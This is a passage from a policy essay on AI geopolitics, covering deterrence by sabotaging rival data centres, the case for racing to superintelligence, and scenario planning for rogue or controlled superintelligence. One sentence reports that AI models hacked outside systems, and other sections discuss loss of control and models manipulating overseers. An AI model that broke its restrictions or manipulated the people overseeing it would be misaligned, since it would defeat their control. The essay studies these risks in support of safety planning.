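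The nuclear part of this is doubtful. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that a nuclear power could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Delaney adds that even a nearly successful attempt to disarm China could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can know, and compare such speculation to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. MAIM depends on what Chinese leaders believe. If they trust their missiles to survive, they have much less reason to attack an American data centre.

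Critics also doubt that one country would ever be far enough ahead. Delaney and Peter Wildeford had argued earlier, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. Mazarr expects slower and more uneven progress, with superintelligence arriving through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. He also expects factories and laboratories to take years to turn its ideas into an advantage. As of late 2026, AI has advanced remarkably fast, as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect, but much further in some fields than in others, as Mazarr argues.

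China could also recognise the danger too late to act. According to Delaney, influential people there are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's kind of model can lead to superintelligence.

### Finding the project and stopping it

To carry out the threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state must find a rival's data centres and also know what the chips in them are doing, because that is the trigger for sabotage. The biggest data centres are easy to find, as MIRI's draft agreement assumed, but satellite photographs of the cooling equipment on a roof cannot show whether the AI inside is answering customers or designing its successor.

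Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal allows for. The critique appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Abecassis points out that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and a foreign spy knows less than they do. A dangerous project may also look like an ordinary one, since a model trained to write better software will usually be better at AI research too.

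It is also unclear when the line would be crossed, because AI already does a growing share of the developers' research and nobody could name the day on which assistance becomes full automation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO airspace, where Russia doesn't know exactly what would get a jet shot down but is still more careful than it would otherwise be. In both examples, though, the victim would notice the act straight away, and a vague line is much harder to enforce when the activity is hidden.

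Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need to see inside a rival's projects before it could make the threat credible. It could instead threaten something it can already see, such as assets unrelated to AI. He thinks that would be unprecedented, and states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

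Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that a state could stop a dangerous project if it found one. They argue that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too large and hot to put underground easily, that the supply chain for chips is fragile, and that security at most developers is lax. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller doubt it, saying that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Abecassis thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay, because developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model and start again. Even the Stuxnet attack on Iran probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He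 admits that this is a small sample.

Sabotage that only delays American development might still be enough. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it sets that development back by at least six months, roughly the American lead that MIRI's draft assumed. So an attack of that size could erase the lead without ending the project. But China would have to keep developing AI in the meantime, and Washington would then see the sabotage as an attempt to win the race rather than to call it off. Delaney expects that to provoke escalation.

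### When sabotage is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how these doubts interact. Suppose a state expects to lose *L* if its rival's project succeeds in the way it fears, and puts the probability of this at *p*. Sabotage would prevent the loss with probability *s*, but would bring harm *C*, which includes the risk of retaliation. The state's expected loss is *p* × *L* if it waits and *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* + *C* if it sabotages the project, so sabotage is better whenever *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*.

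Let *L* be 100, *p* be 0.3 and *C* be 10. If sabotage works half the time, it reduces the expected loss by 15, which is more than *C*, so the state attacks. If it works one time in five, the reduction is only 6, so the state waits. The other rows below change the remaining quantities one or two at a time.

| Invented case | *p* | *s* | *L* | *C* | *p* × *s* × *L* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
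| Visible, concentrated project | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 15 | Attack |
| Hidden or dispersed project | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 6 | Wait |
| Project less dangerous than it looks | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 5 | Wait |
| Higher risk of war | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 26 | 15 | Wait |
| National survival at stake | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10 | 25 | Attack |

The threat has least effect on countries that do most to hide their projects or spread them over many sites, because this can bring *s* below the break-even point of one third and let them escape attack.

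Mistakes about *p* matter just as much. When *s* is 0.5, the break-even value of *p* is 0.2. If analysts report 0.3 and the truth is 0.1, the state accepts a loss of 10 to prevent an expected loss of 5, and may start a war over a project that was probably harmless. If they make the opposite error, the state lets a dangerous project go ahead. Probably no intelligence agency could reliably tell a 10% chance of subjugation from a 30% one. Higher stakes make this problem worse. With *L* at 1,000, the break-even value of *p* falls to 0.02, and a frightened government would need hardly any evidence to act.

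*Superintelligence Strategy* discourages fortified data centres because fortification can give a state reason to attack before it knows whether a rival's project is deadly. For the visible project in the first row, attacking today is worth 15 − 10 = 5. Suppose that the state will learn for certain by next year whether the project is deadly, and that nothing terrible can happen before then. If the data centres stay vulnerable, attacking a project known to be deadly would be worth 50 − 10 = 40. There is a 30% chance that the state will learn the project is deadly, so the option to wait is worth 0.3 × 40 = 12, and waiting is better than attacking today. But if the rival is moving its work into bunkers, which will lower *s* to 0.2, attacking a project known to be deadly next year would be worth only 20 − 10 = 10. The option to wait is then worth 3, so the state does better to attack now.

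A project is dangerous when it is vulnerable now but soon won't be, because its rival is under pressure to attack before the chance passes. A project that is already very hard to hit doesn't create this pressure, because its rival has no good moment left to attack.

Rehman and his RAND colleagues argued that a country loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, since the programme is lost either way. If the leading country values superintelligence at 100 and sabotage works half the time, racing is worth 50 to the leader, less whatever it wastes on its own failed attempts. Stopping is worth nothing, so it races. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping development, because states would tie their threats to especially risky methods and so push the leader towards safer ones. In the example, that works only if the slower, safer route is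 worth more to the leader than the 50 it expects from racing. This depends on how highly the leader values coming first, which a saboteur does not control.

### Whether either side would risk war

Delaney's second claim is that China would carry out the sabotage if it expected to be disempowered, which he thinks is about 60% likely. Great powers already routinely launch cyberattacks on each other, and Chinese leaders would accept large risks to protect their sovereignty. But nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. China also seems to have no long-range missiles that could strike the United States and that Washington would know to be non-nuclear, so the more severe forms of sabotage would be especially easy to mistake for a nuclear attack.

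Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless from outside. Political leaders may well dismiss the subject as science fiction. But they add that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. This would be more likely if the government could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. An attack on data centres would also be a smaller escalation during a confrontation over Taiwan.

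Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely to start one than a state trying to prevent a monopoly. MAIM, by contrast, is mainly about frightened states that have fallen behind. If Burdette and Demelash are right, a leader that has already won may be the greater danger, and by then sabotage may no longer be able to restrain it.

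Delaney again gives a probability of about 60% to the third claim, that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about global dominance, and a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But the US government might think China was bluffing, or hawks might see any concession as weakness.

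Multiplying the three figures gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. By his own definitions, that chance is 42% (0.7 × 0.6), because his second claim already requires an attack that causes a six-month delay. The 25% is the chance that the United States then gives way as well. He also treats the claims as largely independent, although he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to retaliate. His calculation leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the threat is so convincing that nobody has to carry it out. All three figures are one careful analyst's guesses, but they are still more useful than most of the debate because someone who disagrees can say which number is wrong.

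### Whether open threats would make things more stable

The RAND critics' most serious objection is that MAIM would make war more likely. Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because each side could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so neither gained by going first. MAIM, by contrast, depends on striking first. Each government would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, without knowing when the critical moment had come, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A country that reached superintelligence before an attack landed might also be able to block the attack, which gives the leader a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to strike early.

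Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in this way. They compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which relied on pre-emption. They say that many of the dangers on RAND's list come from the race and would exist without MAIM, because poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would still frighten governments. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder, regular talks about what each side could not tolerate, and inspections would at least make governments' reactions more predictable. They also reject the charge of coercion, arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and the state that sabotages it is defending itself.

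MAIM's defenders are right to compare it with a bad situation without MAIM, but that comparison helps their case much less if their forecast is wrong. If Chinese leaders don't now regard American AI as a reason for war, a formal doctrine of sabotage could lead them to do so, and Delaney lists raising China's concern about racing among the steps a MAIM supporter would favour. The talks and inspections look worthwhile under either view. Mazarr also wants confidence-building measures, but he would start with rivals formally promising not to attack each other's AI.

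Abecassis would keep the deterrence but draw the red lines much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of those chips in one place. Other states can watch for these from outside, and they would have years to respond instead of weeks. However, such lines would hold back advanced AI development as a whole and delay some of its benefits. MAIM would then become a way of enforcing something like MIRI's halt on countries that never agreed to it.

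### What a defence ministry would have to build and announce

Adopting the proposal would require changes to intelligence, military planning, public policy and where data centres are built, and a defence ministry controls only some of these.

A ministry would first need good intelligence, since a threat based on bad estimates is worse than none. That would require analysts who understand how developers train models, good sources inside the rival's laboratories, and a standing process for challenging the analysts' conclusions before anyone acted on them. The ministry would also need options for disruption at every level of the escalation ladder, and civilian leaders would need to decide in advance who could authorise each one. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence services and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Delaney also suggests contingency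 plans, so that a leader who suddenly decided to stop a foreign project would have better choices than doing nothing or starting a war.

The government would then have to declare to its rival that a particular activity, such as fully automated AI research, would prompt sabotage. The two sides would also need a channel for clarifying what counted as that activity. A head of government would have to make the declaration, because it amounts to a threat of force against a nuclear power. A small or medium-sized ally could supply intelligence but could hardly make the threat alone.

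The announcement would have to apply at home too. A state that threatened to attack automated research abroad while its own companies pursued it would be trying to win the race to superintelligence. Applying the announcement in the United States would mean restraining private developers, which the Pentagon has no general power to do. It would also rule out a national project to reach superintelligence first.

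The hardest thing for a military to accept would be staying vulnerable. Delaney's list for supporters of MAIM includes placing data centres away from other important infrastructure and deliberately stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor the work and sabotage it without bombs. Weaker security also makes theft easier for criminals and terrorists, which conflicts with the strategy's own aim of nonproliferation. Mazarr instead recommends dispersing, hardening and defending the data centres so that no attack could succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), co-written by Mazarr's RAND colleague Mueller, similarly proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. A government cannot follow both approaches, and the companies that own the data centres are already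 choosing sites and security standards for their own reasons.

It would be hard to tell whether deterrence had worked. If China never automated its AI research, the cause might be American threats, Chinese doubts about the technology, or a shortage of chips. Failure would be easier to recognise, though perhaps only after the first attack. The current stated aim of the United States is also close to the opposite of MAIM. The head of the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office has promised decisive military superiority in every domain. A Chinese planner who had read *Superintelligence Strategy* could take that promise as grounds for sabotage.

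## The case for getting there first

The Pentagon's promise of superiority draws on a view shared by part of the AI safety community, that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, a democracy should build it first. People who hold this view doubt that rivals would honour a halt, and they don't want the side they hope will win to face a threat of sabotage. But safety researchers who favour a lead want extra months to make the technology safe, whereas the Pentagon wants to put AI to military use before its enemies can.

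### Why coming second could be so costly

The argument starts from the same worry as MAIM, that automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a forecast of how superpowers and middle powers would behave, assumes that whoever has the best AI will also improve it fastest, so their lead will keep growing.

Fast progress widens a lead only if more capable systems also improve faster. Suppose American and Chinese systems both double in ability every three months, and the Americans are six months ahead. The American systems are four times as capable, and they will still be four times as capable in five years. If the American systems instead doubled every two months while the Chinese systems still took three, the ratio would grow. Nobody knows which pattern automated research would follow.

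If a lead could become permanent, the leader's character matters a great deal, because citizens of a country that lost to a dictatorship might have no later chance to put things right. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) warned that AI would soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and to alter the balance of power among nations. It concluded that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of governments like China's.

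The military version of the argument is more about using a technology than inventing it. In 1940 France had plenty of good tanks, but Germany had grouped its own in armoured divisions, fitted them with radios and practised using them together. France fell in six weeks. Supporters of rapid AI adoption likewise expect that if both sides can get similar models, the one that has already built them into its planning, targeting and supply will act first.

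### How some safety researchers came to favour a race

Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022, researchers who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI began to worry in particular about what China might do if it reached AGI first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this concern its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series he published in June 2024. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development within a few years. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that the greatest danger would come from a tight race, in which each side abandoned caution for fear that the other would get superintelligence first. A leader that was months ahead could use some of that time to pause and work on alignment. Aschenbrenner wanted to win the race partly so that the leader could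 then end it, by negotiating from strength and setting up an international regime to stop superintelligence from spreading.

Later proposals gave the government a larger role and often said less about safety. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Two months later the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank chaired by Eric Schmidt, used the same model in *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025). In March 2025 Schmidt co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that a national dash for superintelligence would invite sabotage.

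Anthropic's Dario Amodei has tried to keep both parts of Aschenbrenner's argument, writing in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe (summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*). His call in September to "pace the frontier" was an attempt to give up some of the lead for the sake of caution.

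Aschenbrenner saw an arms-control regime as one of the main things a lead could achieve, but others want the lead without the treaty. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that states are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify their power.

### What the Pentagon and the president ordered

In his January 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The Super Intelligence Office, then under its old name, had to make it possible to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Seven "pace-setting projects", including one on AI agents for managing battles, each got a single accountable leader and had to give a first demonstration by July.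 Hegseth also gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days to add a term allowing "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services.

Imperfect alignment is acceptable in some tools. If a model drafts a poor supply plan, a staff officer can reject it, and armies have always fought with equipment that sometimes fails. Accepting imperfect alignment would be reckless in a system that could resist correction, because a single failure could be permanent. Hegseth was writing about getting AI into service, so his rule doesn't show that the Pentagon would accept the same risk with superintelligence. But an organisation that rewards its managers for speed may find it hard to notice when it has moved from tools it can correct to systems that could resist correction.

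President Trump followed with a national security memorandum in June, which replaced one that President Biden had signed in 2024. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet on the memorandum, he directed defence and intelligence agencies to:

- bring in the most advanced models quickly, and from several vendors;
- build high-security computing facilities for future systems;
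- recruit outside experts into an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve";
- make sure that the systems they field are robust, steerable and controllable;
- prevent any company from disabling, degrading or modifying a system that troops depend on without prior approval.

Hegseth must also issue a new directive on autonomy in weapons. The fact sheet gives no date for it, and the only timetable it mentions is an annual review of key guidance. The same month, Trump signed a separate executive order on AI that covers government access to new models.

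Any safety researcher would welcome the requirement for controllable systems. The ban on outside interference is harder to judge. A commander can't have a supplier switching off software during a battle, but a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in a fielded model would need permission to fix it. Whether the ban is wise depends largely on how fast the government could give that permission.

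These orders are easier to check than anything Aschenbrenner proposed because they name officials and, in Hegseth's case, dates. But they measure how fast the armed forces adopt AI. They do not assign anyone to decide when the United States is far enough ahead to slow down, and they would not create a central AGI project, since Trump wants several competing suppliers. The Pentagon could carry out most of Hegseth's strategy under a halt like the one MIRI proposes, which would still allow the use of existing models.

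### Seven safety features for a central project

A government that wanted to build AGI itself would need rules for doing so safely. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the United States has put all AGI development under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should. She drew up seven safety features, using semi-structured interviews with AI safety and governance experts, and borrowed many details from nuclear regulation, aviation and intelligence work.

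| Feature | What the project would need | Possible defence or intelligence role |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports, an emergency line to the president and a protected way to dissent | The National Security Agency could run the emergency line |
| Pause protocols | Danger thresholds, and power for any technical worker to stop a training run | None specified |
| Board oversight | A civilian board of technical experts with binding authority | Defence testing specialists could sit on it |
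| Audit and risk monitoring | One team to scrutinise safety practices, another to estimate the chance of catastrophe | The Pentagon's inspector general could provide some oversight if the project were a defence contract |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rivals and detailed plans for crises | A Pentagon office could do this work |
| Verification project | Technology for checking compliance with a future treaty | Mainly an Energy Department laboratory, with Nvidia under a defence contract |
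| Automated research plan | Limits on AI systems' authority and on how much they speed up the work | None specified |

Technical teams would report every quarter, whenever they scaled up a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of warning signs. Urgent reports would go through something like CRITIC, the system American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to grave threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

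A junior engineer who saw something alarming could stop the training run by calling one duty officer. That officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the decision, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. The president could also order a halt, but only through the duty officer, because the data centre would not be connected to outside networks.

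The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints: before training, after the main phase of training, before internal use, and before the model got access to more data or systems. At each one the technical team would have to present a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe. The board could approve it only by a supermajority. Congress would have to give the board this power. One of the closest precedents, the board that oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons facilities, can make recommendations but can't force the Energy Department to accept them.

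The geopolitics division has the strongest case for being in the Pentagon, because it would need secret intelligence about China and plans for military crises. Hastings-Woodhouse wants plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, the theft of a model, and an attempted coup by people inside the project, which might require military intervention. She would keep the division separate from the teams building AGI, because they would have a motive to exaggerate China's progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet work had made them less careful than they should have been.

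The verification project could operate outside the secret core and work with foreign scientists, as American and Soviet teams did in 1988 when they tested ways to detect nuclear explosions. The plan for automated research is harder because if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore put a hard limit on the speed-up.

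A central project has one clear safety advantage, which is that it could apply a single set of limits without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. China would remain a competitor, though, and these rules would slow the project down. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible by the time the project can train them, which makes pauses likely. She accepts that following her rules would delay AGI until scientists made the necessary breakthroughs. A president who had set up the project to beat China would then have to choose between that goal and the rules.

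The legal basis is also uncertain. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and might allow the government to monopolise the necessary chips, but it is disputed whether that would work without Congress or the courts. The proposal also assumes centralisation has already happened, so it does not specify what event should trigger it.

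### What a lead would be worth

Advocates of racing often treat the meaning of "first" as obvious. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military dominance over a country with more factories or engineers. He sees no reason to assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories and engineers irrelevant.

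The United States has a much larger lead in chips than in models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, an analysis that Anthropic cited put the total computing capacity of chips from China's Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese developers stay close to the frontier, partly by smuggling chips and renting American ones in foreign data centres. Anthropic takes this as a reason to close the loopholes, but it could equally mean that even an enormous advantage in hardware may give a lead of only a few months in models.

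The effect of AGI on the balance of power has had much less attention than who will build it, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted in September (CNAS, 2026). *Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes wrote for CNAS, sets out ways Washington or Beijing might lose power and influence as well as gain them. Considering both possibilities is a better starting point than assuming that the first country to reach AGI must come out ahead.

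In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half the participants gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The first country to build such AI could gain a great deal. But its inventions would still have to go through procurement and production, and spies might soon pass them to a rival. An enemy could also try to deceive the AI in its military systems.

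Frelinger and Mueller think the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. If a country could survive coming second, it would have much less reason to take large risks to come first.

### The three risks of racing

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues make the fullest case against a race. They name three risks: being overtaken by a rival, provoking a war, and losing control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races.

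One objection to racing for superintelligence is that only one country can win, and it may not be the United States. This objection is weak on its own, since it applies to every competition and could equally be a reason to go faster. It is stronger if China isn't racing yet, because an American push might then prompt China to start.

The evidence on that point is fairly good. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. Rendall and colleagues likewise see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public behaviour that looks like an attempt to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States has let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, so it hasn't consistently acted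 like a country in a race either. If this is right, the Pentagon has a real competitor in putting AI to use, but the race to superintelligence that Aschenbrenner describes may have involved only Americans.

The risk of war comes partly from automation. A nuclear power that was falling behind might let AI make launch decisions, fearing its leaders would have too little time to respond. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could look at the same balance of power and both expect to win. Even a false belief that AI could find every hidden submarine might make a state quicker to fire in a crisis.

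Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the most serious risk. Building AGI without regard to safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race shortens the time available for alignment research and draws people and money away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes cooperation and public debate harder. The least careful competitor may then decide the outcome for everybody, and there could be many competitors. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

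A lead is supposed to solve this problem by giving the careful side time. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several doubtful assumptions. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without China attacking first. It would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting a safety regime, or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety. In addition, an American monopoly might help a dictator take power at home.

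Amodei's call for a slowdown in September was a small test of that last assumption. Trump played down the idea within two days, saying "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." He may have thought the danger wasn't yet great enough. But a government whose goal is to stay ahead will find reasons to put off slowing down, and those reasons will seem better as its lead shrinks.

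### What a supporter of racing can answer

A supporter can accept much of this and still want to stay ahead. China's intentions could change quickly, and its developers are only months behind, so the United States might have little time to react if it had slowed down. American companies would also keep competing with one another whether or not China was racing. Some of the instability that could lead to war would arise whenever both sides adopted military AI, regardless of who led. Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection that accelerating AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable.

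How far these answers succeed depends on two quantities, as an invented example shows. A country counts losing control of the system as a loss of 100 and a rival's victory as a loss of 40. Racing brings a 20% chance of losing control, whoever builds the system, and a 20% chance that the rival wins if control is kept. The expected loss is 20 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 40, or 26.4. Slowing down halves the chance of losing control to 10% but raises the rival's chance of winning, if control is kept, to 50%. The expected loss is then 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 40, or 28, so racing is slightly better.

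If racing brings a 25% chance of losing control instead of 20%, its expected loss rises to 31 and slowing down is better. Slowing down is also better if the rival slows down in response. If this cuts the rival's chance of winning from 50% to 25%, the expected loss from slowing down falls to 19. The dispute is therefore largely about how much danger racing adds and whether China would slow down if the United States did. Intelligence agencies could help answer the second question, but the first requires alignment research and cannot be answered by watching a rival.

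The supporter's best reply may come from Rendall and colleagues' own recommendation that countries share solutions to alignment even if they can agree on nothing else, because no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The country with the most capable models is probably best placed to discover the equivalent for AI, since some failures may not appear in weaker models. That justifies being at the front, but only for a country that does the research and shares the results.

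## The case for preparing for several outcomes

Few countries could lead a race to superintelligence. Canada, for example, has no frontier developer. It could sign an agreement to halt development but couldn't bring one about, and nobody would believe a Canadian threat to sabotage an American or Chinese data centre. But its government can watch what the leading developers are doing, decide in advance how it would respond to an emergency, and train the people it would need. Supporters of this approach think defence bodies should neither base their plans on one predicted date for superintelligence nor wait until they are certain it is coming.

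### Warning time and response time

A government can safely wait for proof of a danger only if the proof will come early enough to act on. Armed forces often need years to act. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the example of the US Navy's first Columbia-class missile submarine, whose formal construction began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to an American nuclear warhead typically take a decade. AGI might arrive with much less notice. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a 2026 Canadian study by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, says that AGI and superintelligence could be as little as one or two years away.

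Preparation can narrow this gap because better intelligence brings earlier warning, and a government that already has the plans, legal powers and trained staff can respond faster. MIRI's draft agreement, for instance, would give each state 120 days to find every large cluster of chips on its territory. A country that already kept a register of its data centres would have done most of that work before anyone signed.

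Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue that, because the stakes are so high, governments would be irresponsible to have no plans for AGI or superintelligence even if the chance of either within five years were only 5%. That is reasonable, but high stakes justify spending only if the spending would help. Suppose a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and would do 1,000 worth of damage, and a programme of preparation costs 10. The expected loss is 50, so the programme must prevent at least a fifth of it to be worthwhile. Few programmes could do that against a superintelligence that had already escaped. But if the same programme also prevents 8 worth of damage from ordinary cyberattacks, it needs to prevent only 4% of the expected loss. This is a good reason to begin with measures that would be useful anyway.

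### Five futures discussed in Ottawa

The Canadian study came out of a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

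CIGI built the scenarios from three unknowns: how capable AI will be in 2030 (five levels), whether people will be able to control it (two) and how many developers will be at the frontier (three). These give 30 combinations. The workshop considered five scenarios. Most were extreme, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments usually neglect extreme scenarios.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Main response |
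|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026, more reliable and available almost everywhere | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Encourage adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, and perhaps one breakthrough from AGI | Societies depend on it too much, and people gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
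| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences, each under its owner's control | The owners go to war | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence, under its owner's control | The owner becomes a tyrant, perhaps permanently | Make sure that it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody controls | Humanity dies out or loses all power | Stop anyone from building it |

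The designers assigned no probabilities to the scenarios and find some of them hard to believe. They doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence built by 2030, but they kept the two scenarios in which people succeed because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that outcome.

Leaving out the other 25 combinations created a gap. Both scenarios that stop short of AGI assume that people can mostly control the systems, on the grounds that weaker AI should be easier to control. But in 2026, OpenAI's models had reportedly begun hacking outside systems while still falling short of AGI. A scenario in which moderately capable AI often breaks its restrictions would have been more useful to a defence planner than the stall. The dates are also outdated. In the Precarious Precipice, AI agents in 2030 complete complex tasks that would take an expert hours or days, but agents were already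 often doing this with software by the end of 2026.

The discussion tells us more about how an ally without a frontier developer sees its position. Some of the participants who considered a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody named a benefit. This group was less worried about an American monopoly, because the United States is Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some thought the pragmatic course was "to hope to be on their good side", which is a weak basis for defence policy. The group that discussed an American monopoly was more worried about it. Several of its members saw nuclear confrontation as the main risk, and one thought a rival might start it before the gap in power grew too big, much as MAIM's proponents would predict.

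Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide most of their recommendations into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most of these futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one future. The no-regrets measures include protecting computer systems from attack, detecting new diseases sooner, monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the use of AI in key military decisions. They also include keeping physical copies of important knowledge in case someone has to shut down the internet. The necessary bets include an international agreement that could enforce a moratorium on superintelligence, and agreed protocols for sabotage and retaliation, an idea they take from MAIM.

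Some of the bets would give armed forces and civil defence a lot to do. To deal with a rogue superintelligence, participants suggested networks with no outside connection, stockpiles, and citizen defence brigades modelled on Cold War plans for surviving a nuclear attack. They also discussed using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics worldwide, which they acknowledged would cause mass starvation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it would probably be too late to stop a rogue superintelligence once it could outthink humanity, so they put prevention well ahead of any emergency plan.

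They give more practical advice to countries outside the frontier. If the United States and China won't cooperate yet, other governments should start building agreements that the two could join later. Britain's planned Manchester Compact is roughly an attempt to do this.

### Why present defence plans may not last

Generous and colleagues wrote their paper at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They argue that the weapons and programmes the United States now funds cannot keep it secure on their own, because officials planned them when hardly anyone expected capable AI.

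A planner who orders a submarine to serve until late this century has to guess what science will offer its enemies over that time. To show how badly such guesses can go, Generous and colleagues imagine an analyst in 2010 or 2015 who extends the existing trends in three fields:

- Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate they would have matched the AI system AlphaFold in the 2070s.
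- An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. Faster computers alone would not have achieved this until 2045.
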